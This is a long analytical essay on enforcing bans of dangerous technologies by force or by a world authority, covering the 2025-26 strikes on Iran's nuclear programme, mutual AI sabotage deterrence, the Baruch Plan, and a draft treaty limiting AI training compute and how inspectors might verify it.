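When Israel and the United States attacked Iran, its nuclear programme was much more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing the next day. The United States joined the 12-day war, and strikes hit the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and facilities at Isfahan.

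The bombing destroyed much of the programme, but it also left outsiders knowing little about what remained. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. They were due to visit it on the day the strikes began, and the U.N. agency still does not know exactly where it is.

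Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify its stock of highly enriched uranium since the attacks, though inspectors should check such material every month. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency last estimated the stock in June 2025, at 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

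The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the Americans and Iranians reached an interim agreement aimed at ending the war. Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran replied that they could come only after a final deal, according to Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

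On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) considers a response unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against, can veto any action. In 2006, a similar report led the Council to order Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and to impose sanctions when it did not.

In November, Iran told the agency that Iran could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learned confidential. Saddam's government had feared inspections for much the same reason. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also said that inspectors could not demand access to bombed sites until the agency condemned the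 attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). He said that Iran had put facilities underground because they were vulnerable, not to hide them, though burying a plant makes it harder to inspect as well as to bomb.

Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says it does not want nuclear weapons, but pressure to leave is growing. Members of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill in March. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the government to consider withdrawal, revise its defence doctrine and establish "the necessary deterrence". La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) notes that the idea had previously circulated mainly in parliament. The chairman of parliament's security committee said on 23 November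 that members would pass the bill quickly once the leadership decided, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

The fighting had not fully stopped by early December. American aircraft had struck a missile site on Qeshm Island in November, and a naval blockade of Iranian ports continued. Trump said he would wait until after the new year to decide what to do next, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*. RMF24 reported in *Trump zmienia zdanie ws. Iranu. „Nie potrzebujemy już żadnego porozumienia* that he said on 1 December that he was not seeking any agreement with Iran, and that he had never aimed at regime change but would not mind it.

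Remarks like these make it harder for Iran to believe that stopping would keep it safe. In the model, they raise a, the chance of an attack on a government that has complied. Force has probably delayed an Iranian bomb, because it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace. But Iran has not yet agreed to any stricter limit, and force has made the treaty's existing inspections there largely unworkable. Iran's own choices matter too, since it had enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its power station before the bombing began.

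### Sabotage between AI powers

Iraq, Syria and Iran faced much stronger attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the threat of force to rivals that can hurt each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Suppose one superpower tries to build an AI system far more capable than any other. Losing control of the system would put its rival's survival at risk, and keeping control might let it dominate the rival. Either way, the rival has a strong reason to disable the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each government expects the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, neither should attempt one.

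The threatened sabotage ranges from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this range as a ladder of escalation and suggests that a standoff based on such threats may arise by default. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it.

Using force against refusers requires no treaty, so it is attractive when agreement looks impossible. It could also help rivals that race out of fear of each other, because a government that can stop its rival's project has less need to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence partly for this reason, arguing that it slows both sides while a race speeds both up.

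Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued for backing an agreement with force. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI systems. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even in a country outside the agreement, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent these runs.

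Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how likely the training is to end in disaster. If an air strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, it kills 2.5 percent of humanity on average. A strike that would certainly prevent the training therefore saves lives on average if the training has more than a 2.5 percent chance of killing everyone. If the strike would only halve that chance, the threshold is 5 percent. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is far above both thresholds, but a government that thinks it is close to zero would regard the same strike as an unprovoked act of war.

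Critics of both proposals doubt that governments could detect the dangerous projects. Large data centres are hard to hide, but one that trains a dangerous system can look much like one that serves ordinary customers. Better software might also make smaller, less visible projects dangerous. Defenders answer that spies, hackers and defectors can reveal what a data centre is used for, and that a project employing thousands of people is difficult to keep secret.

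Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies notice 90 percent of real breakthroughs but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

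About 85 percent of alarms would be false. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can wait until missiles have hit it before retaliating, but under mutual sabotage it has to act before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is weakest.

One reply is that a government could first respond to an alarm by demanding an explanation or disrupting a training run electronically, rather than by firing a missile. A mistaken cyberattack would usually do much less harm than a mistaken bombing. Rivals could also agree in advance on which activities would provoke a response, and put their largest data centres far from cities.

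This reply depends on the milder methods still working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack, possibly on a nuclear-armed country, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A government that foresaw this might rush to strengthen its defences, and its rival might attack before it finished.

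The historical precedents are better evidence that force can delay refusers than that it can deter them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear work, cyberattacks on Iran's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The Allies had to hit the same Norwegian heavy water plant repeatedly, and Fuhrmann reports that an air raid that dropped hundreds of bombs set production back by only a few months. Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges and kept enriching uranium, and North Korea built the bomb. None of the three countries abandoned its programme for fear of more sabotage.

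Supporters of MAIM could fairly answer that these governments faced sabotage from enemies they could not sabotage in return. Two AI powers that could each disable the other's work would have more to gain from mutual restraint. No one has yet tried this, and some of the knowledge and trained systems would survive in copies even if a data centre were destroyed.

### What coercion does to consent

A government that joins a ban to avoid being bombed shows only that it prefers joining to being bombed. Its agreement is not the evidence of mutual gain that Buchanan and Tullock looked for. Its consent may also be void under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the Security Council authorised the threat.

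Coercion can still support voluntary agreement among everyone else. A state may be willing to give up a weapon only if it knows somebody will stop its neighbour from building one. A successful strike may also deter undecided governments. As with sanctions, the record may understate this benefit.

Attacks on refusers may also encourage other governments to seek the forbidden capability. Israel and the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has them, has escaped attack. These cases don't clearly show that nuclear weapons prevent attacks, because North Korea's artillery protected it long before it had them, and many states without them have never faced such an attack. But a government with powerful enemies might still conclude that it should build a weapon quickly and secretly.

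Strikes can also make joining a regime more dangerous. Osirak was under international inspection when Israel destroyed it. Members of a regime with inspections have to declare where their facilities are, and if attackers use those declarations, or seem to, honest members may start to see inspectors as people who help attackers find targets.

In November 2026, Iran, Russia and China jointly said that full inspections in Iran could resume only after the threats ended and with "credible assurances" that attacks would not recur, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar. All three have an interest in blaming the attackers for Iran's refusal. But only the United States and Israel can give such assurances, not the inspectors, and no higher authority can make the two countries keep their word.

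## Would an authority able to compel every state be safe?

If individual states enforce a ban erratically, a single body able to bind them all might do better. Governments seriously discussed creating one in 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to give them up.

### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. American advisers, led on technical matters by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then designed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because if a country ran such a plant itself, inspectors could treat that as a violation without having to work out what the plant was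 for.

The advisers left out punishment to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added it, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed swift penalties for violators and said that no great power should be able to veto them, though he wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

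Baruch's authority would have had the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it always knew more than anyone trying to cheat. It would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning atomic weapons first and establishing controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

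Any state that expected to be outvoted would have had similar objections. Most members of the United Nations were friendlier to the United States than to the Soviet Union, and they would probably have decided whether the Soviet Union had cheated and how to punish it. According to a 1947 press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Gromyko warned that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. The timetable also favoured the United States, which would have kept its bombs while the authority surveyed everyone else's uranium.

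Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too. He had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. David Holloway (2020), in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, uses Stalin's papers to show that the Soviet position moved a little. After a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification, Stalin approved a call for permanent inspections under the Security Council. But Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

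The Americans did not bargain much either, and never considered concessions on the authority itself or the order of the stages. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes Oppenheimer's later description of the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the episode that radical schemes for control can attract wide support, but that some of it may be weak and cynical.

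Abolishing the veto might have mattered less than both sides thought. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called the idea "unrealistic". If the Soviet Union had built a bomb in defiance of the authority, the other members would still have had to choose between accepting it and going to war with a great power. A majority vote could have made that war legal, but no less dangerous. The 1946 proposals hinted at this choice by stating that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

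The plan also depended on uranium being rare. By the 1950s, prospectors had found much more of it, and Summerscales thinks controlling the mines was no longer workable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not have the monopoly Baruch wanted.

### A law for every state

The Security Council can already impose a rule on states that never individually accepted it. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. The resolution requires every state to refuse to help such groups get these weapons, to pass and enforce laws against their doing so, and to control its own dangerous materials, borders and exports. It bound even India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

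States had consented to Resolution 1540 indirectly, because every member of the United Nations agrees under its Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. This is the kind of advance agreement to be outvoted that Buchanan and Tullock proposed. But the Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, and several governments complained that it was now writing general laws. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, shared this worry but voted for the resolution.

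The resolution required little that governments strongly opposed, since hardly any of them wanted terrorists to have a bomb. It left the nuclear powers' arsenals alone and set no penalty for states that failed to act. Nearly all states have reported to the Council's committee on their actions, though many have been slow to pass the required laws. So the Council can create a duty for every state when its permanent members agree and the duty hardly restricts them, but this is a much weaker power than being able to take a weapon away from one of those members.

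### The case for binding states that refuse

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, in *Against Consent* (2012), argues that international law puts too much weight on protecting sovereignty. When every state must agree, a rule that would greatly benefit most of the world can fail because it makes a few states slightly worse off. The others could pay them to agree, but such deals are hard to arrange. Guzman would give international organisations, the Security Council and non-binding standards a larger role without requiring every state's consent, but he does not want a world government.

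Nico Krisch argues in *The Decay of Consent* (2014) that letting each state choose its own obligations suits agreements that mainly affect the states making them, but works badly for global public goods, where states can free ride. He found that formal law had mostly kept its requirement of consent, but that powerful states had worked around it through informal groups and by acting alone. If he is right, insisting on consent does not always protect weak states from being ruled by others, because powerful states can move decisions to places where weak states have no vote.

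Bostrom would go much further, at least against the worst technologies. He thinks that where states would gain by striking first, an effective world authority could order them to dismantle their weapons and then inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might keep some nuclear weapons itself in case anyone tried to rebuild. Where a single person could cause a catastrophe, it would also have to make every state watch its own citizens.

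He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems scan the recordings for signs of an attack. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's output.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. The superpowers spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons and lived for decades with a danger everyone recognised, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. A new technology might leave governments only days to respond. He therefore suggests building a surveillance system early and leaving most of it unused.

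Bostrom acknowledges that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch the system on. A world authority could also fall under the control of an ideology or a special interest, leaving no independent country to try something better. Bostrom says that these are serious objections and that he has not worked out whether the benefits outweigh them. He claims only that dangerous inventions are one more reason to want stronger global governance. People who cite him as an advocate of world government often omit these reservations.

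### Who would control the authority?

Public choice economists ask what the people running such a body would want. Roland Vaubel, in *Principal-agent problems in international organizations* (2006), argues that voters have even less reason to watch international officials than national ones. Governments can use an international body to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and its staff can seek bigger budgets and less supervision.

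Vaubel's evidence comes from existing organisations. For example, he found that the International Monetary Fund tended to speed up its lending when governments were about to review its resources, which would make the Fund look short of money. Economic crises might explain some of this, since they increase both the demand for loans and the need for a review.

International officials sometimes act against their agency's financial interests or the wishes of its strongest member. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States, the agency's largest funder, was about to invade on the ground that Iraq possessed prohibited weapons. The inspectors' finding did not stop the invasion. An agency with its own army might have stopped it, but would have been much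 more dangerous if it had been wrong or corrupt.

Capture by special interests might be worse in a world state. A subsidy of $10 billion a year costs each of 340 million Americans about $29. The same subsidy spread over eight billion people costs each of them $1.25, so they have less reason to fight it. Critics of Bostrom's remedy add that national governments already have the power to solve many problems that they instead make worse, for example by subsidising fossil fuels. These subsidies are good evidence that a government able to act in the public interest may not do so, but weaker evidence about a body with one narrow task, which might have no subsidies to hand out.

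The same critics expect a world state to seek out dangerous technologies, because it would need better weapons and surveillance than anyone who might rebel. It might also suppress harmless inventions that threatened its hold on power. Both designs discussed here make the pursuit of dangerous technologies plausible. Baruch's authority would have been the only body allowed to study atomic explosives, and Bostrom's might keep a nuclear arsenal. But nobody has seen how a government without foreign rivals would behave. Without enemies to fight, it might lose interest in expensive weapons.

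The economist Bryan Caplan worries most about how long a bad world government could last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that past totalitarian regimes weakened partly because their leaders died and less committed successors took over, and partly because their people could see that foreigners lived better. Under a world government, people would have no foreigners to compare themselves with. New technology might also solve the succession problem, by keeping leaders alive longer or identifying disloyal followers early. Caplan guesses there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years.

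A little arithmetic shows why duration matters. Suppose a free government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and a dictatorship has a chance e of ending each year. In the long run, the share of time that people spend under dictatorship is

0.01 / (0.01 + e).

If e, the yearly chance that a dictatorship ends, is 5 percent, dictatorships last 20 years on average and the share of time spent under them is about 17 percent. If a dictatorship without foreign rivals lasts a thousand years on average, e is 0.1 percent and the share is 91 percent. The chance of losing freedom in any given year is the same in both cases.

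History offers some evidence about how dictatorships begin and end inside countries, but the thousand-year figure is conjecture. Evidence is mixed even on whether comparison with other countries weakens a dictatorship. West Germany's prosperity helped undermine East Germany, but North Korea has lasted since 1948 beside a much richer and freer South.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in FEE's *A Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* (2017), adds that people could not escape a bad world government by emigrating. He also understates his case through an arithmetical mistake. He says a government with a 1 percent yearly risk of dictatorship has a 37 percent chance of succumbing within a century, but that is its chance of surviving (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Its chance of succumbing is 63 percent.

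### A ban that gets harder to enforce

The power an authority needs can grow over time, even if the technology it restricts stays the same. Matthew Barnett makes this argument about AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Any country that broke a long pause could become extremely rich, which he thinks is a stronger temptation than the one that sustains tax havens. AI would also become cheaper to train, so the authority would have to watch more and more people.

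Barnett supposes that a worldwide ban made computer hardware about ten times as expensive. Since 1945 the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years, and at that rate progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms could cancel it sooner. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months, a rate that would produce a tenfold saving in two and a half years. Stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing small research groups and what they publish.

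He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. His tax example supports him less than it once did, because governments have since made some progress against tax havens with a minimum tax, although they later exempted American companies from part of it. The past rates of improvement are evidence, but they came from a world spending heavily on chips and research. A ban that stopped most of that spending might also slow the fall in costs. The argument also applies mainly to indefinite bans, since a pause of five or ten years would need much less policing.

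### Can limits make it safe?

Supporters of a strong authority can propose several limits on its powers, the simplest of which is a narrow mandate. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy, and Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent disasters that almost everyone wants to prevent. Narrow powers have sometimes stayed narrow. Members of the ozone treaty, for example, normally decide by consensus, but a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, even for members that vote against. Resolution 1540 has not led the Security Council to run national police forces.

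Somin is less hopeful, because the central governments of federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time. A mandate for technology would also be hard to write. Baruch said the line between dangerous and safe activities would have to move as science advanced. An authority that can move the line itself can expand its own powers, but one that needs every state's consent to do so may not be able to restrict the next dangerous discovery.

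Expiry dates would force governments to reconsider the authority's powers regularly. Barnett's examples show that temporary bans sometimes do end. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, and the American moratorium on making certain viruses more dangerous, begun in 2014, also ended. But Germany's three-month halt at some nuclear power stations in 2011 became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power. Officials or industries that benefit from a ban can campaign to renew it, and an authority strong enough to compel every state might refuse to give up its powers when they expire.

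An expiry date can also end a control that most states still want. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the following month. If its mandate had been permanent, Russia would have needed other members' votes to close it.

Rivals could also share control of the authority. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that would operate only with the permission of several independent parties. If each of three powers independently approved 95 percent of justified actions and 20 percent of abusive ones, all three would approve about 86 percent of the justified actions and 0.8 percent of the abusive ones.

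| Who must approve | Justified actions that go ahead | Abusive actions that go ahead | Justified actions that go ahead against one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power alone | 95% | 20% | None against itself |
| All three | 86% | 0.8% | None |
| Any two of the three | 99% | 10% | 90% |

Requiring all three to approve almost eliminates abuse and blocks only a few more justified actions, but it lets each of the three block any action against itself, as the Security Council's veto does for its permanent members. Letting any two decide removes that protection, and is roughly what Baruch wanted. But if two of the three are allies who always vote together, they can do whatever they like to the third, which is the position the Soviet Union expected to be in.

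Three rivals might also cooperate against everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so shared control protects the states that share it better than it protects other states.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, doubted that large problems always need one large authority. She studied polycentric systems, in which many decision-making bodies overlap and act partly on their own. She and her colleagues compared large American city police departments with small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. The small departments usually did as well or better at patrolling and responding to calls, although larger organisations could run crime laboratories more efficiently.

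Overlap helps most with detection. If three agencies each have an independent 60 percent chance of noticing a secret programme, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. A single corrupt or incompetent agency then cannot keep a violation hidden on its own. Nuclear controls already work partly this way, with international inspectors, national spies and suppliers that refuse to sell certain equipment.

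Overlapping authorities are less helpful for stopping a violator. Each may leave the burden of enforcement to another, and a government refused by one supplier can look for another. The police departments Ostrom studied also worked under state and national governments that could step in. Polycentric control therefore suits technologies for which a few gaps are tolerable. If a single gap is enough for a catastrophe, the overlapping authorities need a common superior able to close it.

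Each of these limits can weaken enforcement, but some weaken it more than others. Independent inspectors and published evidence make abuse harder without giving a violator a veto. An appeals court that reviewed penalties after they took effect would slow the authority down less than one that had to approve them first. Limits on who may order an attack on a major power weaken enforcement much more, because a rule that prevents an unjust war can also protect a dangerous programme.

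### The risks of rivalry

A world without such an authority is dangerous too, as the Cuban missile crisis showed. If rivalry between states brings a 0.5 percent chance of a devastating war each year, the chance of at least one such war over a century is 39 percent. An authority that reduced the yearly risk to 0.1 percent would cut the chance over a century to about 10 percent. But if it also had a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, people would have to decide whether the lower risk of war justified a 63 percent chance of dictatorship over the century.

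None of these probabilities is known, and the two outcomes are not equally bad. People can recover from some dictatorships and some wars, but Caplan's argument matters because a lasting global dictatorship might be nearly as hard to undo as extinction. A world government also would not necessarily end war, since some of history's deadliest wars took place inside a single country.

Somin thinks rivalry has also provided safety, because governments with nuclear weapons have feared retaliation. If a world government held all the weapons, nobody could deter it from using them on a rebellious region. He would rely instead on cooperation among a few major powers. Each would know that the arrangement would collapse without its participation, so none could hope to free ride. This approach is sensible for greenhouse gases or banking, where a few economies do most of the harm, but it cannot deal with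 a weapon that anyone could make. It also requires the major powers to agree on how serious the danger is.

A world authority would also depend on states' agreement, at least at the beginning. The powers it most needed to restrain would have to help create it, as the Soviet Union would have had to in 1946. Barnett points out that the alternative might be war against the countries that refused to join, which could cause the kind of catastrophe the authority was supposed to prevent.

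## Could limits on AI development win enough participation?

The most detailed proposal for restricting frontier AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until such systems can be made safe, possibly for decades, and they admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

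### A treaty with two countries at its centre

Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto any decision of the technical body that runs the inspections. The council could admit other powers later, but most member countries would be following limits set by two governments. In return, the council's members would fund the regular budget.

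Under this design, amendments would not need every member's fresh consent. If waiting were dangerous, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately for thirty days, and the council could then make the change permanent on its own. Some governments would probably object to two classes of members, as India did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

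| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when retraining a system older than the agreement | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe, which partly addresses Koonin's worry about giving up beneficial applications.

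The ban would apply to training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some existing systems already exceed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues want a margin because, on past trends, better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to a third every year. At that rate, a developer training at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and, after four years, a system that had originally needed 81 times the limit. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, although they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

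Members would also have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but some would have to move them into larger data centres where inspectors could watch how they were used. Factories could make new AI chips only under monitoring.

A state that joined could own large clusters, buy more chips and keep using existing AI systems, while a non-member could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a non-member tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Every member would promise at least not to impede reasonable measures of this kind, so a state that joined would be accepting in advance that others might use force against a non-member.

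Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. That is plausible for the many countries with no frontier developer, because they would give up little. It is less certain for powers like France or India, which would be asked to let American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs on their territory.

### How much time would a partial halt buy?

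Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

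The six-month estimate has held up. Finke, writing in 2026, relies on a measurement that puts American systems about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The real lead may be longer, because such comparisons cover only systems that outsiders can test, and American companies withhold some of their best ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports, for example, that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic described cryptography research by unreleased Claude models. Chinese companies may withhold systems too.

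A developer that is seven months behind while both are advancing would also not necessarily take seven months to catch up if the other stopped. Chinese companies learn from American releases, so an American halt might slow them down. It might also send American researchers and investors abroad, which would speed Chinese companies up.

The estimate for the rest of the world has less evidence behind it, since no country outside the leading two has had to advance the frontier by itself. If an outsider can gather a ninth of the computing power used to train today's best system, and methods keep improving threefold a year, it will match that system in two years without more chips. With one eighty-first of the computing power, it will need four years. But much of the improvement in methods comes from American and Chinese laboratories, so a halt that included their research would slow it. Cutting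 off outsiders' supply of chips would slow them further. Outsiders would therefore probably need more than a couple of years to catch up under a well-enforced agreement between the two leaders, but less if the agreement let the leaders' companies move elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. By that standard, a halt by the United States alone would achieve very little, and they do not recommend one.

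### How would the halt end?

Governments are more likely to accept a restriction if they know how they could get out of it. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, including nuclear and ozone treaties, and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end because it had achieved its purpose. Members of an AI agreement would need such a rule more than members of most treaties, because they would expect to want the technology eventually.

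Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and experts agree that the methods work. Finke points out that the closer such a condition comes to measuring the real danger, the harder it is for rivals to agree that it has been met. A date is easy to check, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous. Companies would also push to have the condition declared met, and others might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed.

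Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would set the conditions for further development. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members could leave before it finished building a data centre.

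This would make joining less frightening but postpone the hardest negotiation until after everyone has signed. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could also spend the last months preparing for a burst of training, as Finke acknowledges.

### Can inspectors find a training run?

Koonin argues that AI cannot have an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspectors would have nothing to inspect. Making a nuclear bomb takes large plants and rare materials. Even a biological weapons programme may have to order suspicious DNA or test its product on animals. But a data centre training a dangerous AI system looks much like one forecasting the weather, and the finished system is a file that someone can copy in seconds. The methods are already published. Koonin concludes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud computing account.

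Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept part of this. They think it would be difficult to tell what a data centre is doing from signs like power consumption, especially if a government was trying to hide it. But they would start with the chips, which come from a few factories and which frontier developers need by the thousand. Inspectors could use existing methods to count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

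Inspectors could also restrict how fast groups of chips exchange data, for example by letting 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they would be nearly useless in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's software. Like the sensor at the missile plant, this is a good answer to Coe and Vaynman's worry about inspections that reveal secrets.

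Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the other methods need years of research before they are ready. Security devices that could be fitted to existing chips, for instance, might take up to two years to design and test. Developers are also getting better at splitting one training run among many sites, which makes it more important to find small data centres.

Scher and colleagues think clusters equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that a single unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would take two years to reach the amount of training compute at which new systems are banned. A hundred such clusters, secretly linked and working together perfectly, would take about a week. The chips would cost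 about $50 million, which is cheap for a government.

The limit on retraining older systems is even easier to break because it is ten times lower. One cluster of 16 chips could reach it in about ten weeks, and the draft does not require anyone to monitor a cluster that small. Koonin's point about the credit card therefore applies fairly well to modifying an old system, but poorly to building a new frontier one.

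### Would governments want to comply?

Koonin also doubts that better inspections would be enough. He thinks states keep only the agreements that demand little of them. Cheating on a climate treaty saves money, but cheating on an AI treaty could bring an advantage in intelligence, cyber operations and military logistics, and the temptation would grow as AI became more important in war. He expects democracies to comply visibly and authoritarian states to treat compliance as optional, so an agreement would restrain only the countries he worries about least.

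The draft partly answers the point about authoritarian states, because it would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's data centres. But inspections would not persuade a government that wants to win to join.

Scher and colleagues think leaders would change their minds once they understood the danger. If any superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders, no country would gain by cheating. Koonin assumes that whoever gets ahead can use what it has built. The two sides therefore disagree less about treaties than about what AI will do, and governments would have to decide what they believe about that before they could agree on a ban.

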